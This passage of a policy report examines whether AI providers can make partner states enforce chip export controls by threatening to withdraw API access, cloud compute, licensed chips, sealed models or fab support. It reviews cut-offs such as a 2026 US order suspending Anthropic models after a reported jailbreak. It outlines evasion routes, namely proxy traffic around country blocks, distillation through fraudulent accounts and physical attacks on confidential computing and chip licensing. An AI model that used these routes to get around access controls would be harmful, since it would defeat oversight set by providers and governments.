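Donors could withhold aid tranches and suppliers could withhold arms, but this power achieved little when they were unwilling to use it. Sullivan warns that military aid "cannot easily be turned on and off". API access is easy to turn off in practice, but doing so can still be politically difficult. A provider that needs a partner's ports, minerals or military bases may keep supplying access for the same reasons that Washington kept sending arms.

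An AI company with little computing power to spare loses little revenue by cutting off a partner state if other customers are waiting, because it can sell them the capacity the partner had been using. An aid agency that has already reserved money for one country cannot redirect it in this way.

Svensson proposed an "aid tournament", in which a donor would promise a total sum to a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performed. Money withheld from one country would go to another, so the donor would have a reason to reward good policies. Comparing the countries would also help the donor judge their effort. For example, if seizures of smuggled chips fell in every partner state, the smugglers might have changed their methods, but a fall in only one would more strongly suggest that the state had relaxed its enforcement.

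A tournament for AI access has serious drawbacks. Malaysia and Singapore have to share information to trace shipments that pass through both countries, and competition would give each a reason to withhold it. Svensson acknowledges that recipients might instead collude to avoid competing. A partner could also keep all its promises and still lose access because another did better, which would weaken the assurance that compliance will be rewarded. Under Svensson's scheme, the donor can limit how much aid is open to competition. A provider could likewise guarantee basic access to every partner that complies and make them compete only for faster service or earlier access to new models.

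## Technical evidence on what can be withdrawn

A provider that is willing to punish shirking also needs a benefit it can withdraw. A partner that loses API access keeps much of what it gained from it, and a fab that loses its foreign suppliers gradually becomes less able to make advanced chips. The technical evidence therefore does not support a simple division between revocable APIs and permanent weights, chips and fabs.

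### API access

An API customer has an account and one or more secret keys, which its software sends with every request. The provider can refuse a key within minutes, so it could shut out a partner's finance ministry while the country's hospitals kept their access. Keys sometimes leak or get stolen, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, so the provider cannot always be sure who is using an account.

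Shutting out a whole country is harder. OpenAI began refusing requests from Chinese internet addresses in July 2024, but users can get around such a block by sending their traffic through another country. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and refused service to any company in which owners from China or other unsupported countries hold more than half, wherever the company operates. To apply this rule, Anthropic has to find out who owns its customers.

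Nationality is harder still to check. The US directive of June 2026 covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those inside the United States, and Anthropic switched off the two models for everyone instead of trying to separate users by nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, shows why separating them would be difficult. Many requests come from sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that a business has connected to the model, and a foreign employee may be using any of them. Others arrive through another company's cloud service, which might keep passing them on after the cut-off.

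A provider would therefore do better to penalize particular accounts than a nationality. Closing the partner government's accounts would affect the officials responsible for enforcement and few other people. Blocking the whole country would also affect the local offices of foreign companies, and would miss the country's own citizens abroad. Withdrawing one model and leaving others is easy by comparison. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so customers could switch to an older one.

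When API access is cut off, the partner keeps everything the model has already produced. Software the model helped write still runs, and security flaws it found stay fixed. Officials keep the skills they gained, and many of the connections they built between the model and their own systems will work with another model after some testing. The partner loses further use of the model, including any customised version the company hosted for it.

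The partner might also have used the outputs to train a weaker model of its own, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many people believe distillation explains much of the Chinese labs' progress, but several of the leading labs deny it. The accusations rest on the American companies' own records, which outsiders cannot check, and they don't establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation.

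If the claims are broadly right, API access partly transfers capability, because a partner's own model may improve the longer it has access to the provider's. Companies have responded by strengthening their defences, and DeepSeek is reportedly finding distillation harder. But to catch copying, a provider has to monitor its partner's requests more closely, which gives the partner another reason to distrust the API.

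### Rented computing power

The operator of a data centre can end a customer's use as quickly as an AI company can close an account. The customer loses the processors but keeps what it made with them, including the weights of any model it trained and copied out. To prevent a partner from keeping a model this way, the provider would have to limit how much computing power the partner could rent at once, or forbid large training runs.

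When a foreign company owns the data centre, the provider has to use the law, which takes longer. Under the BIS rule of November 2026, operators that already provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The Vanguard USA reported that the threshold is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 processors, so smaller rentals can continue.

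The rule sorts customers by where they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered, which is easier to establish than each user's nationality. BIS expects data centres to check who owns their customers and treats a failure to answer as a warning sign. According to The National Law Review, BIS can also single out one shipment by telling the supplier that the shipment poses an unacceptable risk. A provider could use similar powers against one negligent operator without punishing the whole partner state.

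Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt from the new licence requirement for chips bound for Malaysia and the four other named countries, as long as the exporter reports the transactions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This encourages American companies to run the data centres on a partner's soil themselves, where they can switch off their tenants directly.

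The legal basis for controlling foreign operators is uncertain. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. But BIS had earlier advised that selling computing power was not subject to export rules, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it the authority, apparently because it thought it needed legislation. If a court struck the rule down, Washington would lose much of its power to make foreign operators turn customers away.

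Early reports suggest that losing rented processors slows AI developers. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu has allegedly delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips. Data centres in the region have spare capacity, so the loss of access also harms host countries such as Malaysia.

### Exported chips and renewable licences

A provider can stop new chip shipments within days. The BIS rule took effect on 19 November, three days after the agency filed it, and shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive. Chips already installed keep working until they fail. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100 processors in 2024, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted training roughly 200 times in 54 days. Not every fault permanently disabled a chip, but the owner of a large cluster needs a supply of spares.

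Some researchers want to make installed chips revocable as well. In a 2024 paper on "offline licensing", James Petrie described chips that would stop working unless they had an unused licence from a regulator. The licence is a short digital message that the regulator signs with a secret key. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key stored inside it, then works for the amount of use the licence allows. When that allowance runs out, the chip needs another licence, which its owner can load without connecting the chip to the internet.

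The provider could cut off a partner simply by not issuing new licences, for all its chips or only some. A 90-day licence would give the partner up to three months to settle a dispute before its chips stopped. Licences also reverse the default, since access ends unless the provider renews it. This might help a provider that finds it hard to punish a friend, though World Bank loan instalments also stopped by default and the Bank often paid them anyway.

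Petrie thought that a firmware update, which changes the basic software inside a chip, could add licensing to some existing processors within about a year. Public documents suggested that the H100 had the necessary security features. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), he proposed building thousands of separate licence checks into each new chip, so that disabling one would not bypass the others. Both proposals are designs rather than products that have withstood attack.

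Petrie acknowledges that the firmware version is open to physical tampering, but argues that the equipment might be expensive and the attack hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. These obstacles would discourage a smuggler more than a government, which can afford the equipment and already has the chips. A flaw in the firmware, or the theft of the regulator's signing key, could also free many chips at once. Conversely, an attack that stopped the regulator from issuing licences would shut down the chips of partners that had done nothing wrong.

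The Chip Security Act, a bill that US senators introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, but not an off switch. It would also have the Commerce Department study further measures. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that lets customers confirm where their chips are. Location checks would help a provider notice diversion, which would make the threat of a cut-off more effective even if the chips themselves kept running.

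Nvidia opposes anything stronger. Its chief security officer wrote in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over suspected back doors in its H20 chips. A partner state could easily suspect the same of chips that need a foreign government's permission to work.

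### Weights and sealed machines

A provider can revoke API access, but it has no comparable control over weights that a partner can read. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a partner that deleted its weights could not prove that it had kept no copy.

Licence terms are a weak substitute for revocable access. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Meta prohibited military use of its open-weight models, yet they were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. A partner state might take a treaty more seriously than a software licence, but the provider would still need to detect violations, which could take place entirely inside a government building.

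The provider can instead place a model in the partner's country without letting the partner read its weights. Google, for example, sells an "air-gapped" version of its cloud that can run its Gemini models on the customer's premises with no connection to the internet. The customer's data stays inside the country, and nobody abroad can switch the model off over a network. The provider can still withhold updates and repairs, but it could stop the model only if something inside the machine expired, such as a licence or a decryption key.

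Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights secret even from the people who own the machine. The provider delivers the weights encrypted. The processor then produces a report on the machine's hardware and software, signed using a secret that the manufacturer built into the processor. If the report matches what the provider has approved, the provider releases a decryption key to that machine alone. The weights become readable only inside a protected area, which should be closed even to an administrator who controls the rest of the computer.

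The provider can withdraw the model by refusing to release the key the next time the machine restarts. A partner might never restart it, so the approved software would also need a time limit.

The protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. A partner government would have that access in its own building, for as long as it liked. In October 2025 academic researchers announced TEE.fail, a physical attack that defeated this kind of protection on recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. It also undermined the reports used to verify Nvidia's AI processors. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to prevent.

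The seal may not have to hold for long, because a secret model soon loses its advantage over what anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that models small enough for consumer hardware have matched frontier performance within a year. A partner that needed a year to extract a sealed model would then gain little it could not download for free. But under a halt that also bound open-weight developers, a stolen frontier model would keep its advantage, and the seal would have to last as long as the halt.

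### Fabs

A fab is a less permanent asset than the argument for revocable access assumes. Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told CNN in 2022 that an invader could not operate TSMC's factories. He said they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for everything from chemicals and spare parts to engineering software.

The most direct control is over ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the smallest circuits. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The report concerned ASML's most advanced machines, so it does not show that a provider could remotely disable every fab. Even without a remote switch, these machines need regular maintenance from ASML to keep working well.

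China is a partial test of what happens when suppliers withdraw service. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production there without a licence. ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, and American toolmakers pulled engineers out of the memory-chip company YMTC. The restrictions took effect within days and depended on the kind of chips each factory made.

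The factories kept operating. In 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights found a very advanced YMTC memory chip in a consumer product, and a processor from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in a new Huawei phone that was better than many in Washington had expected. These findings do not show what a complete withdrawal would do, because ASML continued to service many machines in China with staff from other countries. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned to let some of ASML's servicing licences expire.

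States can also apply pressure by restricting chemicals and software. Japan tightened export controls on three chipmaking materials to South Korea in July 2019, but Korean manufacturers avoided serious interruptions by drawing on stocks and finding other sources. In May 2025 the United States told the leading suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China, then lifted the restrictions about six weeks later during trade talks. A fab can keep making existing designs without that software, though its customers would struggle to design new chips.

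No single state controls all these supplies. The United States would need Dutch and Japanese help to cut off a fab, much as it needed French and Canadian help to stop South Korea's reprocessing plant. Having to persuade other governments would slow a cut-off but also make an arbitrary one less likely, so a partner might trust this dependence more than dependence on an API that one government controls.

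A slow cut-off can still deter shirking. In the repeated game with an outside option of 4, the partner's expected loss was 18 when the benefit ended the following year. If a fab instead stays fully useful for five years after the provider withdraws support, and the partner stops enforcing in the meantime, its expected loss falls to about 6.9, still well above the 2 it saves by shirking. But the partner might use those years to find other suppliers. It would shirk if it could raise its outside option above about 5.9 in that time, compared with 7.6 when the cut-off takes effect the next year.

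China has been doing this. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team there had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, although it had not yet produced working chips. Few partner states could match that effort. Speed also matters for safety, which the game does not include, because a provider that discovers dangerous misuse will want to stop it immediately rather than five years later.

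### How good the alternatives are

A partner that loses access to the provider's models can turn to open-weight ones, so its outside option o depends heavily on how far these trail the frontier. Epoch AI measured the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the frontier was not clearly better than that model. The lag between the two dates averaged four months, or six months when the open-weight model had to have a higher estimated score than the frontier. Epoch AI's previous estimate, covering 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

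The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026. Using its own benchmarks, CAISI placed the model about eight months behind the frontier.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures, based on a third index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A partner that distrusted Chinese models, or had promised the provider not to use them, would therefore have had an alternative roughly three months further behind. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

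The gap between open-weight and closed models is somewhat wider in cyber skills. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that on short tasks the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

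A model only a few months behind can be much less capable. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, the leading Chinese model at the time, on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the best models.

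How much a cut-off harms a partner therefore depends on what the partner uses AI for. An office that translates letters might barely notice that its model is six months behind the frontier, but an agency that protects power stations from attackers with newer models could notice at once. A provider has the most leverage over a partner that needs the newest models, and much less over one that mainly uses AI for routine administration.

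The alternatives are cheaper. AISI calculated that one long run in its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model performed worse there than GLM-5.2. A partner may accept a weaker model that costs less and nobody can withdraw. To run the model itself, the partner would still need processors, so a provider that also supplies its chips keeps some influence over its use of that model.

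Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones probably understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, according to Epoch AI, and closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models. A provider that gave partners early access to unreleased models would have more to withdraw.

Other policies can change the gap too. Tom's Hardware suggested that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as their developers lose rented processors and find distillation harder. If this projection is right, restricting computing power could make API access more valuable by weakening the models partners can download instead. American labs do not release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that they publish capable open-weight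 models on a predictable schedule in return for legal protection when they cooperate on security. This would have the opposite effect, because every partner would have better models to download.

### The forms compared

The table lists the forms from easiest to hardest to withdraw, assuming that the provider's own companies run the API and that the locks on licensed chips and sealed machines work as designed.

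| Form | Speed of withdrawal | Selectivity | What the partner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Minutes | Precise for an account or a model, poor for a nationality | Outputs, skills, integrations and perhaps a model trained on outputs |
| Rented cloud compute | Minutes if the provider's companies run it, up to months if foreign operators do | By customer, owner or data centre | Whatever it made and copied out, including trained models |
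| Sealed model on the partner's soil | When its key or licence expires | By machine | Outputs and hardware, plus the weights if it breaks the seal |
| Licence-limited chips (proposed) | When the current licence runs out | By chip | Models it has already trained, and idle hardware |
| Ordinary exported chips | Days for new shipments, no direct effect on installed chips | By country or buyer | Working chips until they fail or become outdated |
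| Fab | Days to stop service, perhaps years to reduce output | By factory | Buildings, trained staff and whatever production it can maintain |
| Model weights | Future updates only | By recipient, for updates only | The complete model |

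## Recorded cut-offs of AI and cloud services

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time government intervention had taken an AI model away from the general public. Companies had already withdrawn AI or cloud services from particular countries and customers, sometimes because of government sanctions.

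### The order of June 2026

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, only three days earlier. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, who used it to defend software against attack.

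The US order limiting foreign access to Anthropic's models arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and took effect at once. It applied even to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality as requests came in, so it disabled both models for everyone. It also asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

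The Commerce Department's letter cited national security but gave no details, so the fullest account of the department's reasons comes from Anthropic, which opposed the order. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) linked the order to a jailbreak that a well-known figure had published on X two days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) instead traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

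Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. If these results are right, foreign users could still get elsewhere any hacking ability the order denied them. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it said that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had also tested the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

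### The terms of restoration

Washington relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, while Anthropic was still working with the government to extend it to the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

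The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and these then went to an older model. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models for testing, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a common security standard for the industry. Some of these commitments continued existing work.

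All of these terms applied to an American company. The US government had asked nothing of foreign governments, so Germany or Malaysia could not have shortened the cut-off by policing its ports better. The order shows how quickly a provider can withdraw access, but it did not test whether the threat of withdrawal makes a partner state enforce anything.

Disputes within the provider's own country may also harm partners. In February, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. No public evidence shows that this dispute caused the June order, and Reuters reported that the dispute had been easing in parts of the government. But a partner that depends on one company's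 models has reason to worry about that company's relations with its own government.

### Kill switch or hasty reaction

Many Europeans saw the order as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for their AI. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Reiners (2026) calls these fears overblown. He argues that officials reacted hastily to an alleged jailbreak and used export controls because they had no other tool. He says a government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so with less harm to its own most profitable companies.

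The form of the order supports his view. A ban based on nationality made little sense as a safety measure, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The ban is better explained by export-control law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if the foreigner is in the United States. Anthropic had called for a law letting the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process.

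Officials' statements were less reassuring to foreigners. On the night of the order, the Pentagon's chief information officer wrote on X that some things mattered more than revenue, and added "America First. Always." When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Both remarks suggest that Washington gave little thought to its allies, though neither shows that it meant to pressure them.

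The provider's motive matters less to a partner state than Reiners implies. In the repeated game, a hasty mistake raises q, the risk of losing access despite complying, as much as a deliberate betrayal does. A mistake may even be harder to guard against, because the partner cannot prevent it by giving the provider what it wants.

The direct loss from such a short cut-off is small. In the example used earlier, access is worth 6 a year more than the outside option, so a partner cut off for 19 days loses about 0.3. The greater harm comes from the partner's loss of trust in the provider. If the partner had thought its access perfectly secure and now expects a 10% yearly chance of losing it for good, its incentive to enforce falls by more than half. A partner that had never trusted the provider would revise its expectations less.

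The June order is also weak evidence of how much damage a later cut-off could do. Hardly anyone can have built an important public service around Fable 5 in three days, and customers could return to the older models they had used the week before. The disruption would be much worse if a hospital system or tax office had relied on a model for two years, or if an order covered all of a company's models at once.

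The cut-off also hurt Americans, who lost the same models. This probably helped to keep it short, since an American company and its American customers shared foreign users' interest in ending it. Dean Ball, a former White House official, expected that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. If companies built such checks, the next order could exclude only foreigners, and Washington would face less pressure at home to lift it. Washington could then carry out threats to cut off access more easily, so its promises to maintain access would be harder to trust.

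### Later American controls

After June, the US government had more say in when American companies could release new models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. The main lesson of the episode, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, was that the government had no set process for approving such models.

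In October Reiners wrote that controls on frontier models had only tightened since June, when G7 leaders discussed access for "trusted partners". As evidence he links to a report on the order against Anthropic, but Washington had lifted that order by then. His claim that the European Union had received no guarantee of future access, even an informal one, is better supported.

The BIS rule of November 2026 did not revive the ban on foreign users of particular models, and it set no conditions for imposing another. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale took this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. A partner therefore could not rely on the word of the export-control agency alone.

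### Earlier cut-offs

OpenAI had never officially offered its models in China, but many developers there used them anyway. In late June 2024 it told them by email that it would begin blocking their API traffic on 9 July. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu quickly offered free use of their own models and help with switching. Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, so the block did not end all access from China.

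Anthropic banned companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025, effective immediately. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the intelligence services, and that the companies might use its models to help the Chinese military or to train competing models. An executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. If Anthropic's later accusations of distillation are right, the ban did not keep determined users out.

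Both companies wanted to deny a service to China or Chinese-owned firms, and neither offered to restore it if users met certain conditions. Three cases involving Microsoft are closer to sanctions, because the government or company behind each cut-off objected to something the customer was doing.

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), over the court's investigations of Israel and the United States. The court had issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged a process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.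 It said it had been in contact with the court throughout, but did not make clear who made the final decision. The warrants remained in force, and the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

In the second case, the European Union put sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian state company Rosneft owns 49%, on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams messaging, although neither Indian nor American law required it to. Nayara said that it had received no warning and could not reach its own data. It sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services on 30 July. Nayara continued to refine Russian oil. The case suggests that a partner using American services may also have to worry about governments other than the American one.

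In the third case, Microsoft enforced its own terms of service. In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's review found evidence supporting parts of the report. On 25 September the company announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It left its other work for the ministry in place. A customer that expects a cut-off can move its data first. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had already moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands before the announcement, and the newspaper's sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

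### How the cases differ

| Case | Who decided | Trigger | Notice | Selectivity | Duration | Cost to the provider | Change in the target's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and China, 2024 | OpenAI | Use from an unsupported country | About two weeks | By country, with Azure still open | Continuing | Probably small, as it did not officially serve China | None demanded; rivals courted its users |
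| Anthropic and Chinese-owned firms, 2025 | Anthropic | Fear of state access and copying | None | By majority ownership | Continuing | Low hundreds of millions of dollars, by its own estimate | None demanded; copying allegedly continued |
| Microsoft and the ICC prosecutor, 2025 | Unclear | US sanctions | Unclear | One person | No reported restoration | The court's later change of software | Warrants stayed in force |
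| Microsoft and Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft | EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | One company | Eight days | A lawsuit | None; Nayara kept refining Russian oil |
| Microsoft and the Israeli unit, 2025 | Microsoft | Press reports and a review | Weeks of public warning | Some services for one unit | Continuing | Part of one customer's business | Data reportedly moved elsewhere |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department | Reported jailbreak | None | Two models, but all users | 19 days for Fable 5, longer for some Mythos 5 users | Sales of both models, and foreign trust | None demanded of foreign users; Anthropic added safeguards |

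Providers usually withdrew services quickly. In three of the six cases, the provider gave no notice, or none that the customer acknowledged. The cut-offs were also often imprecise, though Microsoft could disable particular services for one military unit because it knew which accounts the unit used.

The cut-offs did little to change foreign targets' behavior. The ICC kept its warrants and Nayara kept its supplier, though both were defending something central to their work, and Microsoft restored Nayara's services before the company came under much lasting pressure. The Israeli unit lost its service but had reportedly identified another supplier. Only the June order led to visible concessions, and they came from the American company whose product the government had taken off the market. As with nuclear sanctions, threats that worked quietly would not appear in this record.

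### The nearest case of punishing weak enforcement

None of the six cut-offs punished a partner state for weak enforcement, and there seems to be no public record of any that did. The closest case is the BIS chip rule of November 2026. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the new chip licences for Malaysia and four other countries by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties including a lower status in the American export-control system and temporary export bans on the people or companies involved. It can also add countries to the list.

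The rule is a looser punishment than the one in the repeated game. A licence requirement delays chip deliveries and makes them uncertain, but it does not stop them. The five governments had not promised specific enforcement duties in return for chips, so none had broken an agreement. The rule also exempts American-owned buyers, which spares many of the largest data-centre companies. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, CIMB Bank estimated that Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in the worst case, which assumed six months of disrupted operations and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction.

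Even this partial threat got a quick response. The day after the announcement, Singapore's prime minister said his government could help American officials carry out checks there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore had already worked with them on an inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025, so the offer was not entirely new. Malaysia's second finance minister said his country would comply and was tightening its controls. His government also promised to tell data centres not to serve companies that Washington had blacklisted.

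On 1 December Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim agreed to the US chip export rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Those investors may include the Chinese companies on which Malaysia's data centres rely for much of their business. As with Israel's arms exports to China, the partner seems to have cooperated under pressure except where doing so threatened something it valued more.

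The same day, Malaysia's trade minister told Parliament that officials did not know which companies were importing Nvidia's chips. He had asked Washington for a list of buyers so that customs could register the equipment and check whether anyone later shipped it elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia was partly responsible for this gap because it requires no licence to import AI chips. But a threat to withhold chips or models cannot make customs officers track equipment they have no record of.

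## How partner states have responded to the risk of being cut off

A government that fears losing access to foreign AI will look for a fallback. In the repeated game, a good enough fallback ends the provider's leverage, so what partners have built since the first cut-offs affects how long the threat of withdrawal will work. Governments usually call these efforts a search for AI sovereignty, a phrase that covers several kinds of protection.

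### What governments mean by AI sovereignty

Some governments mainly want to keep their data at home. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would grade cloud services at four levels of sovereignty. The lowest would require a supplier to be established in the EU and to keep customers' data there, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Local storage may make it easier to recover data after a cut-off, but it doesn't keep a foreign model running.

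A government can also insist that models run on hardware inside the country. The supplier then cannot divert the computing power to other customers, though it may still control the key that unlocks the model. If the government holds the weights itself, the supplier loses that control, but the model eventually becomes outdated. A domestic developer can train a replacement if it can get the chips.

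Other governments want several foreign suppliers so they can switch if one raises its prices or withdraws. This helps against a decision by one company, but much less against a decision by the US government if all the suppliers are American.

The third of the EU's four levels deals with cut-offs directly. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that a foreign supplier qualifies only if its home government cannot use its control over the company to interrupt the service and does not stop the company from providing its most advanced technology. The United States did both to Anthropic in June 2026. American companies could still win much of the public sector's business, because the proposal sets requirements according to the risk of each use and, as Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes, does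 not exclude non-EU suppliers outright.

### Freedom of choice and the low priority of catastrophic risk

Few governments expect to build all of their AI themselves. On 17 June 2026, five days after the order against Anthropic, Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on the subject with experts from civil society, industry and universities. The resulting memo, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, suggests "AI agency" as a better name for what countries want, the ability to make choices in their own interest. Countries are likely to combine guaranteed access to foreign models with some domestic capacity in case that access fails. The domestic part tends to be cheaper models that work in local languages.

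The memo gives less reason for optimism about AI restraint. In many middle powers and emerging economies, debates over sovereignty focus on dependence, market concentration and foreign companies extracting value from local data and labour. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and rogue AI agents have not been central to these debates because they seem remote. The June order could have drawn attention to dangerous capabilities, but most of the foreign reaction concerned the American "kill switch".

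If a partner thinks it gains almost nothing from restraint, the provider's reward has to cover nearly the whole cost of enforcement. The workshop's findings come from experts rather than a poll of ministers, and might change after a serious incident. According to Stanford and Carnegie, AI-enabled failures in critical infrastructure could align national interests more closely with managing global risks.

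The memo also considers a bargain much like the one advocates of revocable access envision, in which the United States assures a country of frontier access in return for commitments on safety and security. It lists three obstacles: many countries do not see Washington as a credible long-term partner, safety framed around catastrophe does not appeal to them, and the bargain seems most workable with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. A country on a smuggling route has something else Washington needs, the help of its customs officers.

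Few surveys measure trust in the United States as a supplier of AI. In the closest large one, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in early 2025 whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trusting a government to regulate AI is different from trusting it to keep supplying AI, and Pew asked more than a year before the June order.

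### European plans before and after the June order

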